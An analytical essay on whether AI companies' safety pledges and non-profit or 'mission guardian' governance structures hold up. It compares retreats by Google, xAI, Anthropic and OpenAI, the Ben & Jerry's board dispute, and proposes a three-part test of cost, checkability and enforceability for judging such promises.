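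To decide between the two readings, we would need a company that faced the same competition as the others and had a well-informed guardian who could veto changes to its pledge. None of the four fits this description. If such a company also dropped its pledge, the case for guardians would be much weaker.

The four retreats are not independent evidence either. Where pledges depend on what rivals do, one company that relaxes its pledge can free others to do the same, so the four cases may be closer to a single event. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

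When the Pentagon demanded AI for any lawful use, Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted terms of that kind. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that structure influenced the outcome, because Anthropic has no charitable parent and so can't easily present a controversial contract as income for charity. If so, OpenAI's non-profit made the contract easier to justify, which advocates of non-profit control would not want. The explanation also fits Google and xAI poorly, since they accepted without having a charitable parent. Dario Amodei's views explain the difference at least as well.

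### How each side discounts the other's evidence

Critics of companies tend to treat a kept promise as good marketing. Variant's *AI Governance*, an investor's essay, says that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was easy to make because it served both the company's mission and its financial interests. The essay argues that the real test comes when following the mission means losing money. That is a reasonable objection to a statement that required little sacrifice, but not to every sacrifice that later improved a company's reputation.

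Critics of non-profit boards similarly tend to treat failed boards as proof that the form is bad. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* reports the argument by Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter that "mission guardians", people who can override investors without answering to them, may be "worse than useless". They found only three companies with such guardians (OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's) and judged that the guardians had backfired at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

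When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence, because they thought selling there was inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever shares, and the company lost billions in market value. Unilever responded in 2022 by overriding the directors and permanently giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

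Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman and then lost most of its members. They are right that a guardian who acts rashly can lose the power to act. But three cases, two of them failures, are a very small sample, and its size depends on how one defines a guardian. Danish foundations also outvote investors and have public purposes, and counting them would enlarge the sample considerably and probably lower the failure rate. Before the crisis, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever had settled their disputes privately for about two decades.

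The theory is also hard to refute. Fried and Reiter say that guardians may do too little, because founders and investors press them to give way, or too much, because nobody can hold them to account. Both dangers are plausible, but a critic who always blames inaction on pressure and action on recklessness will find fault with any board. Companies' defenders can be just as evasive when they call every broken promise a sensible response to new circumstances.

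### A rule for both sides

A fairer rule is to count a promise only if the people deciding whether to honor it could expect to lose money or position by keeping it, outsiders can tell from public facts whether the company kept it, and someone who would not profit from a breach has the legal power to enforce it.

Under the cost test, a company gets no credit for a promise that required no sacrifice. Under the enforcement test, critics can't blame a guardian for failing to protect a promise it had no power over, and advocates can't credit guardians with restraint that came from the founders.

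| Promise | Costly? | Checkable? | Open to enforcement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on weapons work | Yes | Mostly | No | Dropped |
| xAI's yearly impact report | No | Yes | Possibly | Never published |
| Anthropic's unconditional pause | Yes | Mostly | No | Weakened |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes | Mostly | No | Kept |
| OpenAI's duty to ignore profit in safety decisions | Yes | No, because the reasons are private | Yes | Unknown |
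| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Non-profit control of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept, with concessions |

Only the last two promises pass all three tests, and the same deal settled both. Two attorneys general kept OpenAI under its non-profit's control against the wishes of its managers and investors, but let it remove the cap on returns. This is good evidence that an outside official can preserve part of a promise that is expensive to keep, but much weaker evidence about how a non-profit board would behave without the official.

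The rule puts Anthropic at a disadvantage because it excludes the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Nobody outside the company could have made Amodei refuse, so the refusal provides little evidence about whether the trust works. It is still evidence against the claim that companies always put profit first.

Both sides should apply the rule before they know the result. For instance, OpenAI's safety committee has the power to delay a release. Someone who thinks companies only pretend to be ethical could say now how long a delay to a flagship model, and what evidence that managers opposed it, would convince them that the sacrifice was real. Someone who thinks guardians are worse than useless could say what the committee would have to achieve to count as a success.
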